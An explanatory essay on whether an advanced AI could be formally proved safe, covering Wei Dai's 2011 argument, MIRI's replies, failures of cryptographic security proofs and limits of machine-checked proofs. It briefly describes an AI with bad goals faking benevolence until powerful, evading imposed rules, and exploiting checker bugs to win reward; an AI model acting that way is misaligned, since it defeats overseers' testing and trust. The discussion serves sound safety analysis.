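# Whether an Advanced AI Design Can Be Formally Proved Safe

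## What is the argument that an AI design cannot be reliably proved friendly?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that an exactly described system has an exactly described property. Engineers apply it to computer chips and operating systems, where one undetected fault can do serious damage. Some researchers have hoped to apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, so that they could know such a system is safe before anyone switches it on. In November 2011 the cryptography engineer Wei Dai doubted that this would work. He argued that cryptographers had tried for decades to prove their schemes secure and were still making mistakes. Proofs about an AGI looked harder to him, and he thought researchers would not have decades to get good at them.

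### What a proof about a system consists of

The seL4 kernel is a convenient example because its developers have stated plainly what they proved and what they assumed. A kernel is the core program of an operating system, which controls what every other program may read and change. A proof about it needs an exact description of the system, which for seL4 is the kernel's C code plus a mathematical model of what such code does. It needs a specification, the exact statement of the property to prove, which for seL4 is an abstract account of how the kernel should behave. It also needs assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, among them that the hardware works as modelled, that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in a sound initial state. The proof itself is a chain of logical steps from the description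 and the assumptions to the specification. The seL4 team wrote most of theirs in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step.

The result is that the kernel does what the specification describes if the assumptions hold. Even then, the result can mislead, because a step in the proof may be wrong or the specification may not match what people wanted. The seL4 developers warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Their confidentiality theorem, for example, covers leaks through the kernel's storage but not leaks through timing, so a program could guess a secret from how long another program took to run without contradicting the theorem.

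### What "Friendly AI" meant, and why testing seemed too weak

The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the term "Friendly AI". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* defined it as AI that has a good rather than a bad effect on humanity. The institute was concerned with systems that would stay friendly through an "intelligence explosion", in which machines good at designing machines improve themselves far past human ability.

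Luke Muehlhauser, a new research fellow at the Institute, described the programme in a September 2011 interview (MIRI, 2011). He did not think that rules bolted onto a machine would hold, because a machine much cleverer than its makers would find a way round any rule that blocked its goals. The goals themselves therefore had to be right, which left two jobs. The first, "friendliness content", was to specify what the AI should aim at, precisely enough for a machine that would take the words literally. In Muehlhauser's example, an AI told to maximise pleasure might fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat the single most pleasant experience possible. The second was to keep the goals intact while the AI rewrote its own code, including the code that made its decisions. Muehlhauser said this would require a decision mechanism that was "somewhat clear and mathematically testable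 for stability and safety", which probably ruled out neural networks as too opaque. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so companies went on to build a different kind of design from the one the Institute hoped to prove things about.

Testing is a good substitute for proof when people can survive the failures and when the system behaves under test as it will in use. The Institute doubted both. MIRI's staff pointed out that a weak AI with bad goals could serve those goals better by faking benevolence until it was powerful, in which case a clean test record would show very little. The Institute's later research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), gave a different reason to doubt testing. It described an experiment in which a search algorithm was set to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular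 signal. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein argued that extensive testing plus a feeling that all would be well was therefore not enough, and that designers needed to know precisely what problem they wanted the system to solve and precisely why it would solve it.

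Self-modification made the problem harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, worried that small risks would accumulate as an AI rewrote itself many times. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive a million rewrites is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. Over a billion rewrites, it is almost zero. No realistic amount of testing could show that the risk per rewrite was low enough. A proof that every rewrite preserves the goals would eliminate these independent risks, provided that the proof was correct.

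Ben Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, reconstructed the Institute's view as the claim that an advanced AGI without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably undergo a "hard takeoff", a very rapid climb to superhuman ability, with dangerous results. He had to reconstruct it because he found no clear statement of the argument in the Institute's writings.

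### The exchange of November 2011

Dai made the argument in the comments on a post of 7 November 2011 on Less Wrong, a group blog about rationality, in which Muehlhauser announced that he was now the Institute's executive director and invited questions. Dai worried that a design would be proved safe, and that the proof or its formalisation of "safety" would later turn out to be wrong. Dai wrote that both errors were still common in cryptography, with "security" in place of "safety", after decades of research into proof methods and definitions. Proving an AGI design Friendly seemed to Dai harder and more error-prone, "probably by a large margin".

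A proof of friendliness would depend on the definition of "friendly", much as a proof in cryptography depends on the definition of an attacker. In provable security, cryptographers first define what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. They then give a security reduction, a method that would turn any successful attacker into a solver of some problem they believe to be hard, such as factoring a very large number. Dai recommended a 2011 review of the field, *Provable Security in the Real World*, in which Degabriele, Paterson and Watson asked why people still heard about attacks on real cryptographic systems three decades after provable security began. Another commenter noticed that the review cited an attack by W. Dai on SSH2, a protocol for secure remote login.

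Another commenter questioned comparing friendliness proofs to cryptographic ones, because proofs that an algorithm is correct seemed to fail much less often than proofs that a cryptosystem is unbreakable. Dai guessed at two reasons for the difference. Algorithms are easy to test, so people can discard incorrect ones and less often try to prove something false. It is also easier to define formally what it means for an algorithm to be correct than what it means for a cryptosystem to be secure. Dai added that friendliness looked even harder than security to test and to define formally.

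The first of these reasons is that the share of accepted claims that are false depends on how many false claims reach the reviewers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers accept every sound proof and also accept one in ten flawed proofs of false claims. If earlier testing has weeded the candidates so well that only 2 per cent of the claims are false, about one accepted claim in 500 is false. If half of the claims are false because nobody could test them beforehand, the figure is one in 11, even though the reviewers are equally careful. An AGI design belongs with the second case because nobody can safely try it out at full power.

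Later experience supports the commenter's view of algorithms. The developers of seL4 report no functional correctness defects in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009, while small defects have appeared in every class of code that the proof left out. They still test the verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes what they intended. This also supports Dai, since testing catches bad definitions as well as false claims, and a kernel's developers can run it as often as they like.

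### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, Dai's reasoning comes to this:

1. Proofs of security in cryptography still fail, after decades of work on methods and definitions.
2. Friendliness is harder to define exactly than security.
3. Testing is less likely to expose a mistaken proof of friendliness than a mistaken proof of security.
4. There will not be decades in which to find such mistakes and improve the methods.

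Therefore a proof of friendliness is likely to be wrong at the moment when people rely on it.

This is an argument by analogy, not a deduction. The record of cryptography gives a baseline for the risk of a wrong proof, and the difficulties of definition and testing raise that risk for AGI. The shortage of time also rules out the slow process of attack and repair by which cryptographers have improved their work. "Likely" is somewhat firmer than Dai's wording, as he wrote of what he feared and what seemed to be the case. A wrong proof does not by itself make a design dangerous, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, but it does mean that people would be trusting the design for a bad reason.

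The baseline would matter less if most security proofs that failed did so for reasons AI researchers could avoid. For example, if the usual cause were a faulty step that human readers missed, computer checking could prevent such failures, as the seL4 record suggests. But it would help only with the first of Dai's fears, because checking a proof's steps does not show whether the definition is right.

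The most widely accepted premise is that friendliness is harder to define, and the people Dai was arguing with accepted it too. The Institute's staff wrote in their FAQ that philosophers and scientists had failed for centuries to explain exactly what a demand like "maximise human happiness" means. A formal definition that survived years of determined attempts to find a harmful system that satisfies it would count against the premise. So would a narrower property that is much easier to define and is enough to prevent the worst outcomes without capturing everything people value.

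Testing may not expose a flawed friendliness proof in time to fix it. Researchers attack cryptographic schemes in public, and users can replace a broken one. But if an AGI behaves well until it has real power, developers may have no chance to replace it. Evidence that weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones would greatly weaken this concern, because developers could then find the flaws in their definitions by testing systems too weak to do harm. Evidence that abilities grow slowly enough for people to notice and correct mistakes would also weaken it.

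The shortage of time is less obvious than Dai made it sound. Among the forecasts that MIRI collected in the FAQ, participants in a 2011 conference at Oxford gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, and attendees of a 2009 AGI conference gave 2045 for an even chance of superintelligence, assuming massive new funding. Those dates left more than three decades, about as long as provable security had existed when Dai wrote. The premise that time is short is stronger if we count only from when there is a design to prove things about. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people could study the abstract problem in advance, but that an account of why a practical system solves it "must wait for the development of practical smarter-than-human systems". The time available is then the gap between having a design and using it, which competition could make very short.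 A large increase in the speed of proof work, or an agreement among developers to wait, would count against the premise.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser returned to the subject in October 2013, in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The post does not mention Dai, but Muehlhauser concedes both of Dai's fears in it. Security proofs depend on unproved beliefs about which problems are hard, they can omit things that a real attacker does, and some contain errors. For similar reasons, no AGI can be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense. Nobody can be completely certain that the specification captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning is free of mistakes. Muehlhauser also thought friendliness much harder to specify than security, because it requires a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at.

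What Muehlhauser defended was the value of proofs as one source of confidence among several. All else equal, a proof gives more assurance than people could otherwise have, and it complements testing. (The post also contains a much bolder slogan, that a design without a proof "definitely won't work", for which Muehlhauser gave little argument there.)

Muehlhauser also suggested that early AGIs might consist of layers, with only the top control layer built to allow formal proofs. Such a proof might show, for example, that the top layer never chooses a plan it has marked as forbidden. This is a far smaller task than verifying a whole AGI. But the markings would depend on information from the lower layers about the world, so if that information is wrong about what a plan will do, the top layer could choose a harmful plan even though the proof is correct.

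The second narrowing concerns Yudkowsky, whom critics often accused of promising a "provably friendly" AGI. Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about the AGI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. A 2005 comment by Yudkowsky, which MIRI later added to the post, is consistent with this reading. In it, Yudkowsky hoped for proofs that an AI's changes to itself were correct, and said that a very long proof is as reliable as a short one if the underlying logic is consistent. Such proofs avoid part of the problem of definition, because "the new code pursues the same goals as the old code" is a claim about two programs and can be stated without a theory of what is good for humanity. But if the original goals were wrong, the proof would guarantee that the AI kept them.

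Some of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that no proof can give certainty. Nobody in this dispute denies it, and the seL4 developers say the same of their own kernel, which could fail if a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory. It is equally true of every verified chip, and it is no reason to stop proving things. The second claim, Dai's, is that friendliness proofs produced in the time available would be wrong too often to rely on. Muehlhauser's reply deals with the demand for certainty but leaves Dai's claim largely unanswered, because a proof can raise confidence and still leave it far too low. The condition "all else equal" may also fail. A team that would otherwise have held back might launch its AGI because it had a proof, and a poor proof would then have made things worse.

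## Why have proofs of security in cryptography so often failed?

Dai's first premise was that security proofs still fail after decades of work. Some failed because cryptographers made mistakes that better checking could have caught. But several of the best-known failures involved true theorems about schemes that attackers could break anyway.

### A true theorem and a broken scheme

In January 1979 Michael Rabin published the first public-key scheme with a security reduction. In public-key cryptography the receiver, usually called Alice, publishes one key for encrypting messages to her and keeps another for decrypting them. In Rabin's scheme, Alice's public key is a large number n, the product of two large primes, p and q, which she keeps secret. *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) uses a slightly more general function, but in the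 simplest version a sender writes the message as a number x and sends x² mod n, the remainder when x² is divided by n. Because Alice knows p and q, she can quickly find the four square roots of that number modulo n, and she picks the one that makes sense as a message.

Rabin proved that anyone who can undo the squaring can also find p and q. Suppose that somebody has a program which takes n and a ciphertext y and returns one of the four square roots of y. Sam, who wants to factor n, can use it as follows:

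1. Sam picks a random number x, computes y = x² mod n, and gives y to the program.
2. The program returns a square root m. Two of the four roots are x and −x, which are useless to Sam. But the program receives only y, so its answer cannot depend on which root Sam started from, and half the time it returns one of the other two.
3. In that case n divides (m − x)(m + x) but divides neither bracket on its own, so one prime divides the first bracket and the other prime divides the second. The greatest common divisor of m − x and n is therefore p or q, and Euclid's algorithm finds it almost at once.

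For example, let n be 77 and let Sam pick 9. The square of 9 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77, and the four square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. If the program returns 2, the difference from 9 is 7, one of the prime factors of 77. If it returns 9 or 68, Sam learns nothing and tries again. The chance that Sam still has no factor after k tries is 1 in 2^k.

Rabin also covered programs that work only occasionally. If a program succeeds on one ciphertext in a thousand, Sam needs about 2,000 runs on average instead of two. So anyone who can quickly decrypt even a small share of the messages can also factor n quickly.

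The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. It also depends on defining the attacker as someone who has only n and a ciphertext, and who succeeds by recovering the message.

Soon afterwards Ronald Rivest pointed out that an attacker can break the scheme by also getting Alice to decrypt ciphertexts of the attacker's choosing, perhaps by posing as a customer who lost some data in a crash. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. The attacker picks x, squares it, sends the result to Alice and gets back a root m, as Sam did with the program. After ten such requests the attacker will have found p and q with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, and can then read everything that people send to Alice from then on.

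The attack doesn't contradict the theorem. Rabin showed that an efficient way of decrypting gives an efficient way of factoring, and the attack uses Alice's replies as the way of decrypting. The assumption that factoring is hard applies only to people who get no help from someone who knows the factors. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) found it ironic that the feature that gave the scheme its extra security also led to its total collapse.

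Rabin had thought of a similar danger for digital signatures. In his scheme, Alice signs a message by taking a square root of it, and he suggested that she first add a random suffix so that nobody else could control which number she took the root of. But Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, observed that the suffix prevents the attack but also invalidates the proof. Someone who can forge signatures in the modified scheme no longer supplies square roots of numbers that Sam has chosen, so Sam can't use the forger to factor n.

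For some years this conflict looked unavoidable. Any proof that forgery is as hard as factoring contains instructions for factoring with a forger's help, and an attacker could apparently follow those instructions with the real signer in the forger's place. Goldwasser and colleagues avoided the conflict by designing a scheme whose proof needs a forger who can handle many different public keys, whereas a real signer signs under only one. But Paillier and Villar, in *Trading One-Wayness against Chosen-Ciphertext Security in Factoring-Based Encryption*, later proved a version of the conflict for encryption schemes whose public key is a single number to factor, provided that the reduction always presents the attacker with that same number.

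### How long the definition of secure encryption took

Counting an attack as successful only if it recovers the whole message is also a crude standard. If the message is either "yes" or "no" and encryption involves no randomness, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter standard called semantic security, under which the ciphertext gives an attacker no information about the message except its length. They also gave a definition that is easier to use in proofs, in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and has to guess which. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

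Early definitions of secure encryption assumed an attacker who only listens. In 1990 Naor and Yung considered chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker can request decryptions before seeing the target ciphertext. In 1991 two groups, Rackoff with Simon and Dolev with Dwork and Naor, let the requests continue afterwards for any ciphertext except the target. Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in 1998 that such attacks were a realistic threat even if nobody decrypts messages for strangers, because an attacker could learn enough from error reports. In a widely used RSA format, a decrypted message had to start with a prescribed pattern, and the receiving computer reported an error if it did not. Bleichenbacher sent altered versions of a ciphertext, recorded which ones the computer rejected, and worked out the message from that. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out in 2004 that his method would have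 failed against a scheme that was secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

In 2004, 25 years after Rabin's scheme, Shoup's *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* described the 1991 definition as "widely accepted as the 'right' definition" and noted that standards bodies demanded it. Researchers wanted semantic security, but they proved that attackers could not tell encryptions of two messages apart. According to Koblitz and Menezes, nobody in the research literature considered until 2002 whether the two properties are equivalent when the attacker can request decryptions. But the accepted definition itself was also being written in several ways. In 2009 Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz reported that researchers differed in how they stated the rule that the attacker may not ask for the target's decryption, and that the resulting definitions were not all equivalent. The same year, Dent's *A Brief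 History of Provably-Secure Public-Key Encryption* said the ultimate goal, a very efficient scheme with a proof in a strong model from a weak and reasonable assumption, had "yet to be reached". More recently, *Revisiting (R)CCA Security*, by Badertscher, Maurer and colleagues, was still comparing the definitions in this family, partly because a needlessly strong one can make schemes slower or require stronger assumptions.

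Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recounts how he and three colleagues defined security for shared-key encryption in 1997 and why the definition fell short. It covered only privacy, while engineers assumed that encryption would also reveal tampering. It offered no way to protect data that has to travel unencrypted alongside the message, such as the address on a packet. It also required good random numbers, which programmers often failed to supply. Between 2000 and 2006, Rogaway and others replaced it with a definition of "authenticated encryption" that addresses all three problems. The old definition fell short because it didn't match how people used encryption, not because anyone's proof was mistaken.

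Even a definition that seems settled can fail when people find new uses for a scheme. In 2004 Koblitz and Menezes wrote that Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest's 1980s definition of a secure signature had "stood the test of time". Fifteen years later they listed it among the inadequate ones. It requires that nobody can forge Alice's signature on a new message, but it does not stop Bob from creating a key of his own under which Alice's existing signature is also valid. Few people would want to do that to a signed letter, but in an online lottery where players sign their numbers, Bob could use the trick to claim Alice's prize. In 2015 researchers found an attack of this kind on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues the certificates by which browsers recognise websites. The attack would have let someone obtain a valid certificate for any site, but the developers fixed the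 protocol before deployment.

### Four places where a proof can go wrong

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into a description of the protocol, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself, and collect examples of failures in each part.

#### The description

Koblitz and Menezes's most striking case of a faulty description is Bluetooth. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key. In the mode that Koblitz and Menezes examine, the devices work with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. Fixed formulas define how to add two points. One device picks a secret random number a and sends the point A = aP, where P is a public starting point and aP means a copies of P added together. The other picks b and sends B = bP. Each can now compute abP, and its x-coordinate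 becomes their key.

An eavesdropper who sees A and B cannot feasibly work out abP, but an intruder between the devices could replace A and B with other points. The protocol therefore has a second phase. Each device feeds the x-coordinates of A and B, and random numbers they have exchanged, into a hash function, which scrambles its input into a short string of bits. Each device then displays a six-digit number derived from the result, and the owner presses OK if the two numbers match.

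In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called "a rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann published an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. Their intruder changes both y-coordinates to zero. The six-digit numbers still match, because they depend only on the x-coordinates, which are unchanged. The altered points lie on different curves from the one Bluetooth uses, and adding such a point to itself gives the equivalent of zero. The devices still compute with these points, because the addition formulas do not involve the constant in which the curves differ. A device arrives at zero if its number, a or b, is even, and many implementations turn that zero into the key 0. Each number is even half the time, so in 25 per cent of pairings both devices end up with the key 0, which the intruder also knows.

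Lindell's proof did not rule out the attack because of an easily missed simplification. He treated the curve as an abstract group, a collection of objects that can be added together but have no coordinates. With no x-coordinate to single out, the devices in his version hash the whole of A and B, and the intruder's change would make the two displays differ with probability 0.999999. The real devices hashed only the x-coordinate of each point, so the theorem was about a slightly better protocol than the one in the products, which shipped each year in numbers equal to about half the world's population. The devices could also have blocked the attack by checking that each point they received lay on the right curve.

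A security proof can lead designers to remove protective checks. When Hugo Krawczyk redesigned a key-agreement protocol called MQV in 2005, he dropped a check on public keys because it seemed unnecessary for his proof. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof had flaws, and that attack worked on some versions of his protocol, HMQV.

#### The definitions

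Security definitions for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, repeatedly fell behind attackers. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined authentication with a mode of encryption called CBC was secure, and he told users that current implementations were safe. But his model left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. It also gave every packet a fresh random starting value, whereas TLS 1.0 reused the last block of the previous packet. In 2003 Canvel and colleagues recovered text by observing whether a server rejected an altered message because of its padding or for another reason. In 2011 Duong and Rizzo exploited the reused block.

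Meanwhile the designers of TLS had nearly removed the observable difference between the two kinds of rejection, leaving only a tiny difference in timing that they thought nobody could use. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure under a definition in which the attacker cannot tell why a message was rejected, and they warned that the result might not apply otherwise. Two years later AlFardan and Paterson used the timing difference in an attack. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, dropped CBC.

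Paterson also co-wrote the 2011 article that Dai recommended. In it, Degabriele and colleagues judged Krawczyk's proof "mathematically correct" but said his model did not accurately capture how the protocol works in practice. They also understood why engineers were sceptical, since people who take a proof as absolute may lose confidence in security proofs altogether when they see an attack that the model doesn't cover.

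#### The assumptions

Rabin's assumption was well tested because many mathematicians had tried to factor large numbers quickly, and he could expect others to keep trying. Many later schemes depend on problems invented for the purpose. The designers of one encryption scheme claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that an attacker would need about 2^80 steps. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one recommended setting and 30 minutes for another. In 2013 Garg, Gentry and Halevi introduced approximate multilinear maps, which researchers soon used to build many new protocols. Researchers proposed four versions of the central hardness assumption for these maps, and others showed that all four were false.

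Koblitz and Menezes think incentives are partly to blame. Someone who solves the artificial problem that a proof assumes is hard may invalidate the proof without breaking the scheme, and the scheme's promoters can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem. So the people best able to test such assumptions have little reason to try.

#### The proof itself

Some proofs are wrong. One was for a method of checking many RSA signatures at once. A signature s on a message M should satisfy s^e = h(M) modulo n, where e is a public number and h is a hash function. To save time, the checker multiplies all the signatures together, raises the product to the power e, and compares the result with the product of all the hashes. The proof assumed that the messages in a batch are all different, although the definition of security did not require this. Suppose e is 3 and nobody has signed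 the message M′. An attacker multiplies one genuine signature by h(M′) and adds three copies of M′ to the batch, each with 1 as its signature. Both sides of the comparison then gain the factor h(M′)³, and the batch passes.

The first major failure of a security proof for an important scheme involved OAEP, a way of formatting messages before encrypting them with a function such as RSA. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994 with a proof that cryptographers widely took to cover chosen-ciphertext attacks. Victor Shoup later found a gap in the proof that, according to Koblitz and Menezes, had gone unnoticed for seven years. Other cryptographers soon found a different proof for OAEP used with RSA, and in 2004 Shoup listed that combination among the schemes in an international standard. Still, Jacques Stern and three colleagues concluded that people had overlooked the basic point that proofs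 themselves need time to be validated through public discussion.

The security proof of OCB2, a scheme that encrypts and authenticates a message in one operation, contained an error that hid a weakness. OCB2 appeared in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made it a standard in 2009. The review before standardization missed the problem, and researchers found practical attacks only in 2018.

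A correct proof may also be worthless at the sizes people use. Rabin's reduction takes little computation, since Sam needs only two runs of the program on average. Other reductions take so much that even a fast attack would yield only a hopelessly slow solution to the hard problem, which is consistent with the problem being hard. For one choice of parameters in lattice-based cryptography, a leading approach to resisting quantum computers, Koblitz and Menezes report a loss of 2^504. In another case, researchers recommended extracting 9 bits per step from a random-bit generator with a 768-bit modulus, relying on a formula that holds for sufficiently large numbers. With the actual numbers put in, one version of the theorem gave no protection, because it covered only attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number.

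### How long the errors lasted

Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable security proofs, all for schemes of practical importance, that turned out to contain fallacies. Most appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences.

| Subject of the proof | Proof published | Flaw reported | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP formatting for public-key encryption | 1994 | 2002 | 8 |
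| Signature schemes | 2002 | 2012 | 10 |
| Identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 | 2 |
| GCM authenticated encryption | 2004 | 2012 | 8 |
| HMQV key agreement | 2005 | 2007 | 2 |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC message authentication | 2005 | 2016 | 11 |
| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 | 3 |
| XLS symmetric encryption | 2007 | 2014 | 7 |
| Tweakable encryption | 2007 | 2015 | 8 |
| Equivalence of two idealised models | 2008 | 2011 | 3 |

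Going by these dates, the flaws took between 2 and 11 years to come to light, with a mean of 6.2 years and a median of 7.5. (The dates give eight years for OAEP, one more than the paper's count.) One of the flawed proofs appeared in the 2006 paper on triple encryption, in which Bellare and Rogaway warned that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable" and that cryptography might be approaching "a crisis of rigor".

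Koblitz and Menezes mostly blame working conditions. Researchers publish at conferences with strict deadlines, the proofs usually go into appendices that reviewers do not have to read, and nobody wins much recognition for checking someone else's work. The number of papers posted to the field's main preprint archive has also grown, from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018.

The table cannot show how often proofs fail, because it includes only notable proofs in which somebody had found a flaw. The accompanying text lists dozens more flawed proofs but does not estimate how many proofs cryptographers published in the same years. The delays are also biased, probably downwards, because the table leaves out flaws that nobody had found when it was compiled. The figures support a narrower claim, that when an important proof in cryptography is wrong, several years can easily pass before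 anyone notices, even though finding the error would establish a researcher's reputation.

### What the proofs were worth

A flaw in a proof is not always a flaw in the scheme. GCM is in the table, and yet TLS 1.3 adopted it in place of CBC. The clearest evidence comes from Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute, whom Koblitz and Menezes nominate as the field's most prolific finder of flaws. They describe the outcome for ten of the schemes that Nandi and various co-authors examined:

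- For four, someone could repair the proof or replace it with a correct one.
- For CBC-MAC, a repaired proof gave a weaker guarantee.
- For another, the repair needed a new kind of hash function, of which the authors gave no practical example.
- For two, new attacks showed that the claimed level of security was wrong.
- The last two were completely insecure. The designers of one modified it, and the other, XLS, was withdrawn.

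About half the claims survived in some form, which is a reason not to read the table as ten broken schemes. The sample is small, though, and includes only proofs that one unusually good critic thought worth attacking.

Rogaway defends the approach on the grounds that a reduction gives engineers a number they can use. CBC-MAC uses a block cipher, a basic encryption component such as AES, to produce a short tag that shows whether a message has changed. Rogaway calculates that an attacker who has tags for a billion one-kilobyte messages has at most a 2^(−55) chance of forging another, about one in 36 million billion, plus whatever chance there is of breaking AES itself. An engineer can therefore concentrate on whether AES is sound. This bound comes from an older proof, not from the 2005 CBC-MAC paper in the table. Rogaway co-wrote both, with different teams.

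Koblitz and Menezes are harsher critics and would drop the term "provable security", but they too defend proofs. Writing one forces designers to be precise and complete. A proof rules out certain kinds of attack, so testers can spend their time on the remaining kinds and on the assumptions. If a designer cannot make a reduction work, the obstacle may point to a real attack. They also warn that designers who alter a protocol to make a proof go through sometimes open it to attacks that the model leaves out.

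None of this evidence compares schemes that have proofs with schemes that do not, so it cannot show whether proofs have made cryptography safer overall. Lindell analysed Bluetooth because people had often found vulnerabilities in unproven key-exchange protocols, sometimes many years after release. Dai's premise requires only that proofs still fail after decades of effort, and the evidence for that is good. Leading researchers have published flawed proofs about important schemes, practical attacks on supposedly proven schemes were still appearing in 2018, and the errors often lasted for years. The evidence does not support a stronger reading of the premise, that a typical security proof is probably wrong.

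For AI, the causes of these failures matter more than their number. Checking the logical steps more carefully could have caught the errors in the signature-checking proof and in OAEP, but not the problems with Rabin's scheme, Bluetooth or TLS, because those proofs were about an attacker or a protocol that differed from the real one. People found the differences by attacking schemes that were public and usually in use.

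Koblitz and Menezes trace much of the trouble with definitions to cryptographers' having human opponents who are "clever, devious, and powerful". A friendly AI would not be an opponent, which is one reason to expect fewer such surprises with AI. But a proof of friendliness is supposed to cover the case in which the designers got the goals slightly wrong. In that case, an AI that found its way round the rules, as Muehlhauser expected, would be a more capable opponent than any cryptographers have faced.

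## What errors remain when a computer checks the proof?

Dai feared that a proof of safety would contain a mistake, and also that its definition of safety would be wrong. Cryptographers wrote most of the flawed proofs described in the last section for human readers, who often skipped them. Having a computer check every step should reduce the risk of a mistake in the proof, and this section is about how much.

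### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. The author writes an exact claim, called a statement, and a proof term, an expression built from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Every expression in Lean has a type, just as 3 has the type "whole number" in many programming languages. A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same kind of task as checking that a program never passes a word to a function that expects a number.

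People seldom write long proof terms by hand. They use search programs called tactics, or an AI model, and neither has to be trustworthy, because Lean passes whatever they produce to its kernel. The kernel of a proof assistant is a small program that works out the type of the proof term by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system, such as seL4.)

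Suppose a programmer wants to prove that an automated purchasing system never overspends, and expresses this as the claim that the money left over is never negative:

```
theorem never_overspends (budget spent : Nat) : 0 ≤ budget - spent :=
  Nat.zero_le (budget - spent)
```

The statement is `0 ≤ budget - spent`, and the second line is the proof term. `Nat.zero_le` is a library theorem that proves 0 ≤ n for any natural number n. Here n is `budget - spent`, so the term's type matches the statement and the kernel accepts it.

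The theorem is true but does not rule out overspending. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 up, so Lean's subtraction on this type stops at zero. With a budget of 5 and spending of 8, `budget - spent` is 0, and 0 ≤ 0 holds. The programmer should have written `spent ≤ budget`, which cannot be proved for arbitrary numbers because it is false for these two. A kernel cannot detect this kind of mistake because it has no information about what the programmer intended.

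### Ten steps and ten thousand

Yudkowsky argued for machine-checked proof in the 2005 comment that MIRI reprinted. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided in the age of the universe, but that engineers could get a machine-checked proof by choosing the intermediate lemmas themselves. He wrote that such a proof would still not be certain, because the axioms might be inconsistent "for all we know or can formally prove". But if they are consistent, he argued, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure".

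If a human reader misses an error in one step in a thousand, a ten-step proof has a 99 per cent chance of containing no missed errors, but a ten-thousand-step proof has a chance of only about 1 in 22,000. A kernel, by contrast, applies the same few rules at every step, so if it applies them correctly, extra steps add no risk. This is why Yudkowsky thought proof could stop small risks from building up as an AI rewrote itself, though in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* he denied that the aim was absolute safety.

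Computer checking covers the steps from the axioms to the statement, but not whether the definitions in the statement are right. A proof about a large system usually needs more definitions, more assumptions about hardware and more axioms describing outside software than a proof about a small one. Any of these can be wrong, so the risk of error usually grows with the size of the system, even if the number of logical steps no longer matters. For a self-modifying AI, the risk stays constant only if every rewrite relies on the same definitions and assumptions. If the AI moves to new hardware, for instance, it needs a new model of that hardware, which may be wrong.

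### Bugs in the checker

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found, on average, one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used proof assistant now called Rocq. Lean has had bugs too. One defence is to run the same proof through several kernels. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (November 2026). Cross-checking does not help if the fault lies in the logic or the statement, which are the same for all the kernels.

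A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to hit on an input that the kernel mishandles. An AI that gets a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof might find such an input by making many attempts, so independent kernels matter more when AI writes the proofs.

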